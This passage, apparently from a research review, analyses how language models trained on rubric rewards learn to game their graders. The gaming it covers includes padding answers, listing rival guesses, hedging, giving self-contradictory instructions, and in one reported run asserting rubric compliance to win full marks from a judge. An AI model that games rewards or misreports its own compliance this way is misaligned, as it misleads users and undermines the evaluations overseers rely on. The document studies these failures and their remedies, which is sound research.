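*From Structure to Validity* (2026) got a different result with rubrics used only for evaluation. It found that neither a different weighting scheme nor combining scores through a hierarchy consistently improved a judge's accuracy, and concluded that the design of the items matters more. The two findings are compatible. Answers in an evaluation typically weren't written with the scoring formula in mind, so several formulas may rank them alike. In training, a policy keeps producing whatever the formula favours, so small differences between formulas can grow over hundreds of steps.

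### Items that must hold together

Liu and colleagues' own remedy, ProRubric, keeps what the items ask for but stops the policy from collecting them one at a time. Before training begins, a language model sorts each rubric's items into two to five groups and writes a short description of each group. The description says what a good answer achieves and includes a failure clause, which names faults that void the whole group. The group's weight is the sum of its items' weights. In symbols,

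$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \,(1 - f_k) \prod_{j \in G_k} s_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $G_k$ is the set of items in group $k$ and $W_k$ is their total weight. The tick $s_j$ is defined as before, and $f_k$ is 1 if the failure clause applies and 0 otherwise. One unmet item makes the product zero, so the group gets no credit. The formula expresses the intended rule, but in practice the judge reads the description and gives one verdict for the whole group instead of ticking each item separately.

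The formula shows why an isolated item now earns little. Under a sum, a sentence with probability $p$ of meeting item $j$ has an expected gain of $p\,w_j/W$, where $W$ is the rubric's total weight. Under grouping, the sentence helps only if everything else in the group holds and the failure clause does not apply. If the probability of that is $q$, and it does not depend on the new sentence, the expected gain is

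$$p \cdot q \cdot \frac{W_k}{W}$$

Grouping therefore multiplies the gain by $q\,W_k/w_j$. In a group of eight equally weighted items, the multiplier is $8q$. If each of the other seven items has an even chance of holding, and no failure clause applies, $q$ is about 0.008, and the gain from the sentence is a sixteenth of what it would be under a sum. If each holds with probability 0.9, $q$ is about 0.48, and the gain is nearly four times as large as under a sum. The reward thus gives the policy an incentive to finish a nearly complete group, and hardly any to add single mentions across several groups. If the answer misses the decisive item, $q$ is zero for every other item in the group, so none of them can make up for the miss.

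The 32 items about the car accident became four groups, with weights of 59 for recognising an emergency, 118 for explaining the likely causes, 36 for describing the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that doesn't send the user for urgent care now loses all 59 points of the emergency group.

The failure clause also applies to an answer that sends the user to hospital at once but leaves out the advice not to eat or drink. For this part of the reward, a mostly correct emergency referral is then worth no more than advice to stay at home. The automatic checks on the groups confirm that each item appears exactly once and that the weights are positive, but not that the groups make medical sense.

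| Way of combining the items | Average length in characters | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original items in groups | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 10,600 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 11,500 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 9,600 | 33.5 | 36.9 |

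Grouping the original items without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, which is the strongest evidence that summing items causes part of the harm. The evidence for failure clauses is weaker, because removing most of them lowered the score by 2.3 points, less than the 2.7-point spread between ProRubric's own runs. Partial credit did about as well as the all-or-nothing rule, so the rule isn't essential, and Liu and colleagues don't claim it is. Their claim that the policy should not earn points for each item on its own is better supported.

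Putting everything into a single group would seem to remove compensation. A single group matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage, probably because it gave the policy less to learn from. About two thirds of the time, all eight answers to a prompt received the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce.

On the message about the baby's fever, the policy trained with ProRubric wrote 5,277 characters and met both of the physicians' criteria. Its answer was half the length of the other one, but still about 800 words long in reply to a five-word message.

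### Compensation between groups

ProRubric recovered 10.8 points of appropriateness, but the model's score of 36.8 was still well below the 54.1 it had before any training. Rewards for different groups still add up, so in the car-accident rubric an answer that fails the emergency group can earn the other 174 points, three quarters of the total. Adding material therefore still raises the reward, and ProRubric's answers grew to more than three times their original length.

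The editing test shows the same weakness. Under ProRubric, deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 2.2 points and naming one item raised it by 2.2, so on average a single mention still made up for the loss. Grouping did penalize some padding, since adding a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points, whereas under the sum it had raised the reward slightly.

Combining ProRubric with other measures helped more. Liu and colleagues added one fixed item, weighted as much as an average group, that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 43.1 with no loss of coverage. They don't count this item as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. With a KL penalty of 0.01 instead of the fixed item, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, with answers averaging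 4,900 characters. A plain sum with the same penalty scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage. Both the untrained model and imitation of good answers, which scored 66.3, did better on appropriateness than all of these versions.

Other researchers have tried to stop points on any rubric item from making up for a failure on an essential one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that drops to zero if the answer fails one essential item or only partly meets two. In the car-accident case, an answer that failed an essential item about urgent care would then earn none of the 233 points. The method depends on somebody labelling the right items as essential, and it probably gives the policy little to learn from on hard prompts, where every attempt may score zero.

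Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a less drastic rule. They record which items depend on others, so that an answer earns little for an item if it has probably not met that item's prerequisite. For example, an answer that recommends the wrong drug should earn little for the dose. They report better results with this rule than with either a plain sum or a strict gate. Unlike ProRubric, their method needs someone to mark the dependencies.

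### Tasks where breadth is useful

Summing items doesn't harm every kind of answer. Liu and colleagues trained separate models for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, and scored answers to 200 prompts in each field on four general criteria: addressing the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. Two judges also compared the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained on the sum, without seeing any rubric. The percentages in the last two columns leave out ties and cases where a judge's preference changed with the order of the answers.

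| Field | Change in appropriateness, sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

Answers worsened most in medicine, where naming an item also gained the most reward. In science, where an item may require deriving a threshold energy, 195 of 300 such edits left the reward unchanged. Science answers still became less appropriate, because adding correct material that no item required raised the reward by 10.8 points. A policy can therefore dilute an answer with substantive material as well as with empty mentions. Liu and colleagues do not settle why writing improved, but they suggest that a writing policy may work new material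 into the text instead of adding it at the end.

Both judges preferred the trained model in writing and, by a smaller margin, in dialogue, even though its dialogue answers had become less appropriate. In science they disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually chose the trained model's longer answers for their completeness, but almost none of those answers passed when it checked them against the criterion about unhelpful material. GPT-5.6-luna did not rate the completeness as worth the length. The judges also disagreed about the remedy, ProRubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80% of decided cases.

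For some tasks, the longer answer is better. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions drawn from survey articles, the sum beat ProRubric 62.9 to 61.1, partly because ProRubric's policy sometimes left out niche methods that a literature review should list.

Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but language models, not clinicians, checked whether the trained models' answers met them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with a collection of physicians' verdicts, close to the average physician's 0.65. The gap was wider on complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57.

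## Hedging between rival answers to secure a match

Coverage hedging offers rival answers to one question so that whichever is right can match the item, unlike the padding described so far, which adds points that can all be true at once. Hedging of this kind takes three main forms.

One way to hedge is to list several candidates, such as "the treaty dates from 1648, or possibly 1659 or 1678". This answer can match an item that names any of the three years.

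Another hedge is to argue both sides and give no verdict. Suppose a homeowner asks whether to fix a mortgage rate now or wait. The rubric has five equally weighted items: four arguments for the option its author preferred, and a clear recommendation of that option. If a policy has a 60% chance of guessing that option correctly, its expected score is 0.60 when it argues for and recommends only its best guess. If it argues both sides and recommends nothing, it is guaranteed 0.80. Adding its best guess as a recommendation raises the expected score to 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. This reward therefore favors covering both sides, but not leaving out the verdict. Leaving it out can raise the expected score only if a wrong recommendation loses marks. If a wrong recommendation loses as much as a right one gains, leaving it out scores better on average whenever the guess is less than 50% likely to be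 right.

The third form adds a caveat for every outcome. "The rash should clear within a week, though it may last longer, come back, or need a prescription" can match items on recovery time, recurrence and treatment, and almost no outcome could prove it wrong. Calibrated hedging would also include how likely each outcome is.

### What a list earns under different grading rules

Suppose a policy gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a correct answer earns 1 point. What it should write depends on how the grader treats the wrong candidates.

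| Grading rule | Name one | Name two | Name all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit if the reference answer appears anywhere | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Credit by word overlap (F1) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| No credit if a rival answer appears too | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first rule is substring matching. Word recall, which measures how many of the reference's words the answer contains, gives the same result here. A rubric judge applies much the same rule if it checks only whether the answer mentions the required fact.

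F1 is a compromise that takes account of the length of the answer as well as what it contains:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

The table applies to single-word candidates. Giving two candidates scores 2/3 if one is right, so the expected score is 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53, slightly more than for committing to one. Adding a second candidate raises the expected score whenever it is more than half as likely to be right as the first. Writing "or" between the two names removes this advantage, because the extra word lowers the expected score to 0.40.

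The strictest rule resembles the one in SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The answer "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect, as does one that names Weghorst and adds, while admitting uncertainty, that van Dijk may have scored too.

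SimpleQA does allow a response to express doubt about a single answer. Its grading instructions, reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), permit hedging and guessing if the response fully includes the reference answer and contains nothing incorrect or contradictory. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) includes an example about the names of Barack Obama's children. The response says that most people would say Malia and Sasha but that the speaker is unsure and would have to check, and it is marked correct. Adding a second, rival answer would lose the point.

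Google researchers later revised these instructions for *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. They had the original grader mark each response ten times, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Hedges and soft refusals were among the recurring causes of this variation. Under the revised instructions, an answer that names several candidates without committing to one counts as not attempted. Not-attempted and incorrect answers both earn no credit, but the distinction matters if incorrect answers are penalized.

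How well a strict rule works depends on how reliably the judge applies it. If the judge overlooks the rivals with probability $m$, naming all three candidates earns $m$ on average, which beats committing to one when $m$ is above 50%. Naming two earns $0.8m$, which beats committing only when $m$ is above 62.5%. In this example, even a judge that overlooks rivals almost half the time discourages lists. When the policy is less sure of its best guess, committing earns less, so the judge has to be more careful.

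Strictness also has a drawback, because some questions have more than one right answer. SimpleQA avoids this problem by including only questions with a single, indisputable answer, but developers who write rubrics for open-ended questions can't do the same.

### Search agents that learned to list answers

The clearest evidence that training can produce lists comes from search agents, models that query a search engine several times and then give a short answer. Developers often reward these agents by comparing that answer with a reference string, which amounts to a rubric with one item.

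*MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three different rewards for its answers. The first was the share of the reference answer's words that the model's answer contained. The model added a lot of irrelevant information, and its answers became much longer. The second reward subtracted a penalty for length. Answers became considerably shorter, but the paper reports that the model still exploited the reward by listing possible answers within the shorter length.

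The penalty's settings help explain why. It applied only to answers more than eight times as long as the reference, so a model could name three or four candidates about as long as the reference without penalty. Beyond that point, each doubling in length added 0.2 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.8.

The third reward came from a larger model that judged whether the answer agreed with the reference. Training with it scored 34.71 points higher than training with word recall and 19.48 points higher than training with the length-penalised version. The same larger model also scored the evaluation, so part of the advantage may come from training with the judge used in the test. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the model listed candidates under any of the rewards.

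In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a controlled experiment. They wanted a model to give several answers when a question has several, and they varied the penalty for wrong extra answers. Their automated search for alternative answers found at least one for 19.0% of 49,938 training questions. They checked 100 of the accepted answers by hand and agreed with 96.

They trained the model with GRPO and a reward based on F1 over whole answers instead of words. Precision here is the share of the model's answers that match a reference answer, recall is the share of reference answers that the model finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean. An answer in the right format receives

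$$R = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if nothing matches} \\ 1 - \alpha\,(1 - F_1) & \text{if at least one answer matches} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much the reward drops for an imperfect response. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a response with one match earns at least 0.8, however many wrong answers it also contains. The expected rewards for the three candidates above, with one reference answer, are as follows.

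| Answers named | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Two | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Three | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In training, the model with $\alpha = 0.2$ quickly learned to list many answers, and the number kept rising. With $\alpha = 0.4$ it gave a moderate number, and with $\alpha = 0.8$ it settled at nearly one answer per question. Since only this parameter changed, the experiment is good evidence that a small penalty for wrong answers causes the model to list many.

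According to the table, giving two answers should still raise the expected reward slightly at $\alpha = 0.8$, which doesn't match what the model did. The discrepancy probably comes from the invented probabilities. A second answer raises the expected reward only if it is more than about 8% as probable as the first at $\alpha = 0.2$, 17% at 0.4 and 42% at 0.8. Many questions have a second answer above the 8% threshold, but presumably few have one above 42%.

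Zhang and colleagues chose 0.4 for their final model, which may still hedge to some extent. They describe the model as adapting to the ambiguity of each benchmark, and it does give more answers where more questions are ambiguous. But on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, it gave more than one answer to 47.1% of questions, while their own check found valid alternatives for only 19.7%. On all seven benchmarks with both figures, the model gave more than one answer 1.7 to 2.5 times as often as the check found valid alternatives. The check relied on answers from five earlier models, so it surely missed some valid alternatives, but the gap is so consistent that guessing probably explains at least part of it.

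### Long answers that are not lists

Other search-agent studies report longer answers but don't show that the extra words are rival guesses. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared three rewards on one 7-billion-parameter model: exact match, whether the answer contained the reference string, and F1 over words. They noticed that the model trained with the second reward often wrote long responses with extraneous information around the correct answer.

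Their test scores show only a small effect on the answers themselves. The gap between the containment score and the exact-match score is the share of answers that include the reference along with other words. On HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions, the gap was 11.6 points for the model trained on containment and 7.4 for the one trained on F1. Averaged over three benchmarks, the gaps were 9.0 and 7.6. Song and colleagues may have limited the effect by allowing only a short final answer and tightening the format rules whenever they saw the model exploiting them.

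In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe something closer to deliberate coverage. In preliminary experiments with a reward they call exact match, the policy tended to write excessively long answers to raise its chance of including the correct one, so they switched to F1. An answer with extra words should fail an exact match, so the reward was perhaps looser than its name suggests. Two other studies found that exact match keeps answers short. Song and colleagues saw shorter responses with it than with either alternative, and *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports an average answer length of 2.42 words or word fragments with exact match, against 2.85 with F1.

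Answers can also lengthen without hedging. In *SanSi* (2026), a model's short answers to factual questions averaged 2.6 words before training, 3.6 after training with one reward, and 5.5 with another. A grader marked at most 0.7% of the answers as hedged under any reward. A typical addition was a date, as in "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". Part of the cause was a reward that often treated an answer with one extra word as equivalent to the shorter version. A developer who used length to detect hedging would have wrongly concluded that the model was hedging.

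### Thin evidence from rubric training

The evidence that rubric rewards produce coverage hedging is much weaker. In *QUBRIC*, hedging language increased faster than answer length, but words such as "may" and "possibly" also appear in honest answers and don't show that the policy gave rival answers. The unresolved answer about the feverish baby in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* resembles a both-sides answer, but one case can't show how common such answers are.

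A rubric-trained policy may also learn to claim that its answer meets the rubric, which is easier than hedging. If the judge credits such claims, the policy has no need to cover the possible answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, first trained a model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, and then trained it further on a rubric reward for science questions. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for statements about their own correctness, structure or compliance with the rubric. One response stated that it met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with an instruction not to credit such claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The keyword search did not look for rival answers, so the run does not show how often they occurred.

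The mechanism found in search agents should also apply wherever a rubric item requires one specific fact and the judge gives credit for any mention of it. It is uncertain how large the effect is in ordinary rubric training.

### When a rubric favours false certainty

A rubric can also push in the opposite direction. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 169 tasks that press for a definite conclusion when an honest answer has to say that the supplied documents can't support one. Each task has a certificate, which lists the claims an honest answer may and may not make.

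One task requires a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. It also requires complete fidelity to the documents, which report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on hospital patients. A language model wrote a 100-point rubric for the task. The rubric awarded 15 points for giving one percentage, 15 for using no language of uncertainty, and 20 for the figure 0.0%, on the reasoning that a lack of trials meant a probability of zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents support no estimate, scored 36.

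According to the rubric's notes, a refusal should get none of the 30 points for form. If the judge followed the notes, those points account for nearly half of the 64-point difference. The rubric's author had partly copied the user's demand for certainty into the items and partly mistaken an absence of evidence for evidence of zero.

Whether item counting rewards hedging therefore depends on the rubric. With the three candidates from earlier, a rule that credits any mention gives 0 for "I can't tell", 0.5 for one guess and 1.0 for the full list. A policy that admits it doesn't know scores lowest, even though the full list tells the reader little more. If the rubric also has items for giving a single figure and sounding certain, one confident guess can outscore the list, but "I can't tell" still scores lowest.

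Qin and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure can occur. For each task, one model wrote a rubric without any hint that the question was unanswerable. A second model read the rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible, and a third scored that answer and an honest one. A fourth checked the second model's answer against the certificate. The rubric failed if the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. For three Claude models, most failures came from tasks with insufficient evidence, where 52% to 60% of rubrics failed, and none came from questions with a false premise.

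A blanket rule against hedging doesn't solve the problem. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, a generic rubric that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalised hedging failed 64% of the time. Rubrics built from the certificates never failed, but they had an advantage because the final check used the same certificates. Adding an instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence lowered the failure rates of three rubric-writing models from 36%, 42% and 67% to 22%, 36% and 49%. A developer who wants to stop models from listing rival answers is therefore better off penalising those answers, as SimpleQA does, than penalising expressions of doubt.

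The failure rates are uncertain. Qin and colleagues used three different models to check the same rubrics, answers and scores for dishonesty, and got rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. The attacking model also had access to the rubric, which a policy in training normally lacks.

In a small test without an attacker, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 difficult tasks. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the answer the rubric scored highest was always honest. The other five tasks had no honest answers, so choosing by rubric score gave a dishonest answer on 27.8% of all tasks, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. Picking the best of five answers is a much weaker search than hundreds of training steps, so the result doesn't rule out that a policy would eventually learn to give false figures. But it shows that a rubric open to attack can still favour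 honest answers among those a model ordinarily writes.

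## Contradictory answers and checking an answer against itself

If a judge rejects lists of rival answers, a policy can still get past it by stating each answer without hedging. In the surgery example, the same answer tells the patient to stop the blood-thinning drug and to keep taking it. A patient who reads both instructions doesn't know what to do, and one who remembers only the second may go into the operation with the drug still in their blood.

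### How separate verdicts credit both instructions

A judge that marks items one at a time can credit two contradictory instructions and still mark each item correctly. Suppose the surgery rubric contains the items "tells the patient to stop the drug five days before the operation" and "tells the patient to keep taking the drug as prescribed". If the opening line of an answer contains the first instruction and a later line contains the second, the judge ticks both items, because no item covers whether the patient can do both.

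At 0.10 per item, an answer with one instruction earns 0.10 and an answer with both earns 0.20. Hedging on a single item raises the expected reward only when the policy is uncertain, but here the contradiction raises it even when the policy can reliably give the right instruction. A careful answer could also earn 0.20 by telling the patient to keep taking the drug until five days before the operation and then stop. Two bare instructions earn the same reward and are easier to generate.

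Some pairs of rubric items contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a language model to group the items of a rubric, and the prompt includes a warning that some may be "redundant, mutually exclusive, or simply wrong". Where items reward incompatible answers, the model is instructed to state the correct position, using an expert-reviewed reference rubric to settle the conflict. In all four training sets, however, the reference rubric just repeated the same items, so the model had only its own knowledge to go on. Liu and colleagues don't count these conflicts, but such contradictions are plausible in RubricHub, whose rubrics combine the output of several models. Checking a rubric for contradictions still takes little effort, since thirty items make 435 pairs and a developer needs to compare them only once, before training.

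Judges often see the whole answer but mark each item separately because they are instructed to. The training judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* receives all the items in one request, with an instruction to evaluate each independently. The judge prompt in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) also forbids adding criteria that the rubric doesn't contain. Both instructions are sensible, since the first keeps one strong impression from influencing every verdict and the second stops the judge from applying its own preferences. But a judge that follows them can't mark down a contradiction unless an item covers it.

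Shan and Shao list as a weakness of summed rubrics that separate verdicts may miss interactions among the items. A single overall judgment can take these interactions into account, but a developer can't easily trace the score to particular items. Grading all the items separately but in one request doesn't seem to capture the interactions. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges grade each medical item in isolation instead, agreement with human experts shifted by less than 1.5 percentage points. This is a weak test for contradictions, because the answers, which came from GPT-4 models that hadn't been trained with a rubric reward, probably contained few.

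The RubricHub item that forbids "medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions" gives less protection against contradictions than its wording suggests. Such items carry little weight, and they are all-or-nothing, so an answer that already fails the item because of a false statement loses no more points for contradicting itself. The judge also has to check for both errors and contradictions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often credit an answer for meeting only part of a compound item, as a judge would here if it checked only for medical errors.

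### What counts as a contradiction

Two claims contradict each other if they can't both be true of the same person, at the same time and in the same circumstances. Good answers often contain sentences that conflict only when read out of context.

| Kind | Example | How the sentences relate |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "Stop the drug five days before the operation. Take it every day through the morning of surgery." | Both apply to the same patient on the same days |
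| Conditional advice | "Stop five days before. If you have a mechanical heart valve, keep taking it until your cardiologist has agreed a plan." | They apply to different patients |
| Reported disagreement | "One guideline says five days and another says three." | The answer asserts only that the guidelines differ |
| Self-correction | "I wrote three days above. That is wrong for this drug, and the right figure is five." | The answer withdraws one of the claims |
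| Rule with an exception | "Never skip a dose. The only exception is the five days before surgery." | The exception narrows the rule |

Mistaking conditional advice for contradiction would be especially harmful in medicine, where the right action often depends on facts the user hasn't given. For the message about the feverish baby, one of the physicians' criteria explicitly allowed guidance for each likely situation. A condition is useful if the reader can find out whether it applies and would act differently as a result. "If stopping is right for you, stop" is consistent, but it doesn't help the patient decide whether to stop.

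Answers that report a disagreement between sources raise a similar problem. In some of the tasks that Qin and colleagues collected, credible sources give incompatible facts, and an honest answer has to acknowledge the conflict. A checker that removes the words "according to" before comparing claims would flag the honest answer as contradictory and pass one that gave a single source's version without mentioning the conflict.

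### One contradiction from a training run

The only documented case of a contradictory answer from a policy trained on a reward that counts items is in an appendix by Ryu and colleagues, and no one has measured how often such answers occur. The problem is to find the work that the force field $\mathbf{F} = -y\,\mathbf{i} + x\,\mathbf{j}$ does on a particle that travels once around a circle of radius 1. The policy correctly gets $2\pi$, but then adds a verification step stating that the field is conservative, which would make the work around any closed path zero. To support this, it offers the function $x^2/2 - y^2/2$, whose gradient is $(x, -y)$, not $(-y, x)$.

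The policy now has two values for the same quantity. It writes that the work "is still calculated as above", repeats $2\pi$, and concludes that the field is not conservative "when considered in the context of the specific closed path". Ryu and colleagues say the answer concludes that the assumption in the verification step was incorrect. That reading is generous, because the answer never withdraws the claim that the field is conservative. The condition it adds to reconcile the two claims makes no sense, since being conservative is a property of the field and not of one path. The answer therefore fails both as a self-correction and as conditional advice.

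The example doesn't show that the contradiction earned any reward. GPT-5.4, which Ryu and colleagues used as a reference judge, labelled the whole verification step unnecessary for the rubric. The training judge may have labelled it differently, but a simpler explanation is that a 7-billion-parameter model kept writing after finishing its answer and made a mistake.

Length alone could produce contradictions in this way, without any incentive to contradict. In the same paper, a sample of 40 untrained answers contained 723 units of about one sentence each. That is about 18 units per answer, which can be paired in 153 ways. Training on coverage made medical answers 3.8 times as long. At the same sentence length, that gives about 68 sentences and 2,300 pairs, or about 15 times as many chances for a contradiction. Most pairs concern unrelated subjects, but padding often returns to the same subject.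 Another answer that Ryu and colleagues print, about coughs and allergies, signs off, starts again and signs off again. It recommends the same three antihistamines four times, though the four versions happen to agree.

Deliberate attacks have produced related failures. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) collects answers that score higher than a rival on a rubric but lose to it when a model compares the two without the rubric. One category is answers that satisfy rubric items but also include wrong or unsafe content that no item covers. This category could include self-contradictory answers, but it doesn't single them out. The attacks in Qin and colleagues' work likewise insert a definite false claim, which doesn't need to conflict with another claim in the answer.

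It is therefore still a prediction from the reward formula that a policy would learn to give both instructions in the surgery example because each can earn a tick. Shan and Shao name three ways in which policies exploit the wording of rubrics, but self-contradiction isn't among them. The three are padding, satisfying one criterion in a way that hurts another, and repeating a rubric's keywords. Self-contradiction could also go unnoticed in existing experiments. For example, the rubric-free judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues gave no separate score for consistency.

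### Splitting the answer into claims

A consistency check starts by dividing the answer into claims. Ryu and colleagues use a language model to do this, so that they can judge whether each part of an answer is necessary and correct. The model divides the answer into units of about a sentence and changes the original wording only where a unit needs it to stand alone, such as replacing "it" with "the drug". It discards greetings, headings and phrases that only organise the text. Dividing at line breaks instead sometimes split the text in places that made no sense.

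Smaller units are easier to compare but lose context. If a program splits "stop five days before, unless you have a mechanical heart valve" at the comma, it creates an unconditional instruction that the answer never gave. Similarly, "Keep taking the drug" is conditional under the heading "If you have a mechanical heart valve", but without the heading it contradicts the advice to stop. In a later step, Ryu and colleagues show the judge the headings as context and warn it that a unit's meaning may depend on its heading or neighbouring units. This precaution is even more important when checking an answer for consistency.

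The next step is to write down what each claim applies to. For the surgery answer, the checker would record the patient, the days, whether the claim is the answer's own or someone else's, and whether a later sentence withdraws it.

| Claim | Patient | Days | Whose claim | Withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stop the drug | Any | Last five days before surgery | The answer's | No |
| B. Take the drug daily | Any | Up to and including the day of surgery | The answer's | No |
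| C. Keep taking the drug | With a mechanical valve | Until the cardiologist agrees a plan | The answer's | No |
| D. Three days is enough | Any | Last three days before surgery | A guideline's | No |

Claims A and B overlap in every column and give opposite instructions, so they contradict each other. Claim D conflicts with nothing, because the answer only reports it. Claim C is harder to check because a patient with a mechanical valve is also "any" patient, so A and C contradict each other if read literally. The checker has to recognise that C is an exception and narrow A to patients without such a valve. If an answer made both claims without signalling the exception, the reader would have to work this out.

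### Comparing pairs or reading the whole answer

Once the checker has the claims, it can compare them two at a time. It usually does this with an entailment model, a classifier that takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Alternatively, the checker can give the whole answer to a large language model and ask whether any of the claims conflict.

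The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, because $n$ claims make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 780 pairs for 40 claims. Mahmoud and colleagues trained for five passes over 12,519 medical prompts with 16 answers to each prompt, which comes to about a million answers. If each answer made 40 claims, checking them all would take about 780 million comparisons. A judge that read each answer as a whole would need about a million requests, and a developer could add the question of whether the answer contradicts itself to a request that the training judge already receives.

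False alarms are a worse problem than cost. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs as contradictions, and its mistakes are independent. A consistent answer with 40 claims (780 pairs) would then get about eight false alarms on average, and only about 1 in 2,500 such answers would get none. Even at 0.1% per pair, more than half of them would get at least one. To keep that share below 5%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 15,000 pairs.

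A checker can reduce the number of pairs by comparing only claims about the same subject. If the 40 claims fall into eight subjects of five claims each, 80 pairs remain. But the checker may then miss a contradiction between different subjects, such as between a paragraph on clots and a paragraph on dosing.

Some contradictions appear only when three or more claims are read together. An answer might advise the patient to stop the drug five days before the operation, give the operation date as the 14th, and advise taking the drug through the 12th. Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not. Forty claims make 9,880 groups of three, so comparing every group is hardly practical. A judge that reads the whole answer can detect the problem with the dates, though it may also miss a sentence from several thousand characters earlier. In their matching step, Ryu and colleagues treat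 consistency as a property of the whole and tell the judge not to attribute it to particular sentences. A developer who wants to cancel the credit for two specific claims also needs the judge to identify them.

### How reliable a whole-answer check might be

The studies of rubric training don't measure how well their judges find contradictions, so the evidence on accuracy is indirect. Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 40 answers. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.70 for the correctness of single units, and from 0.80 to 0.85 for which of two whole answers was better. Judging sentences one by one therefore looks less reliable, but comparing two whole answers is also an easier task, because they often differ in obvious ways.

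Liu and colleagues tested something closer to a consistency check. They added a fixed item that requires an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Like a consistency check, this item requires the judge to assess the whole answer, though it doesn't mention contradictions. To test it, they edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how often the training judge marked the item unmet.

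| Version of the answer | Item marked unmet |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% |
| Reworded, same content | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation inserted | 80.5% |
| Rubric terms added | 81.7% |

The judge's verdicts changed when material was added but barely changed when the most important sentence was missing. This is mildly encouraging because a contradiction usually enters an answer as added material, but the number of false alarms is a concern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures and classified 52.0% of those on the original answers as unwarranted. If the sample was representative, the training judge wrongly failed about 28% of ordinary answers. For versions that differed only in detail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified 67.3% of the failures as unwarranted.

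Adding the item to the plain sum in training still raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so false alarms that are equally likely for every answer add noise without favouring any kind of answer. They do damage when they fall mostly on one kind. For example, a consistency check that often mistook exceptions for contradictions would steadily train the policy to avoid exceptions.

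### Turning a contradiction into a score

A developer can respond to a detected contradiction by deducting a fixed amount, cancelling the credit for the two claims involved, or giving the whole answer zero. These rules have very different effects in the surgery example. The focused answer earns 0.40 from items 2 to 5. Its instruction to stop the drug has a 60% chance of being what item 1 requires, which adds an expected 0.06, for a total of 0.46. Adding the instruction to keep taking the drug, which has a 30% chance of being right, raises the expected total to 0.49.

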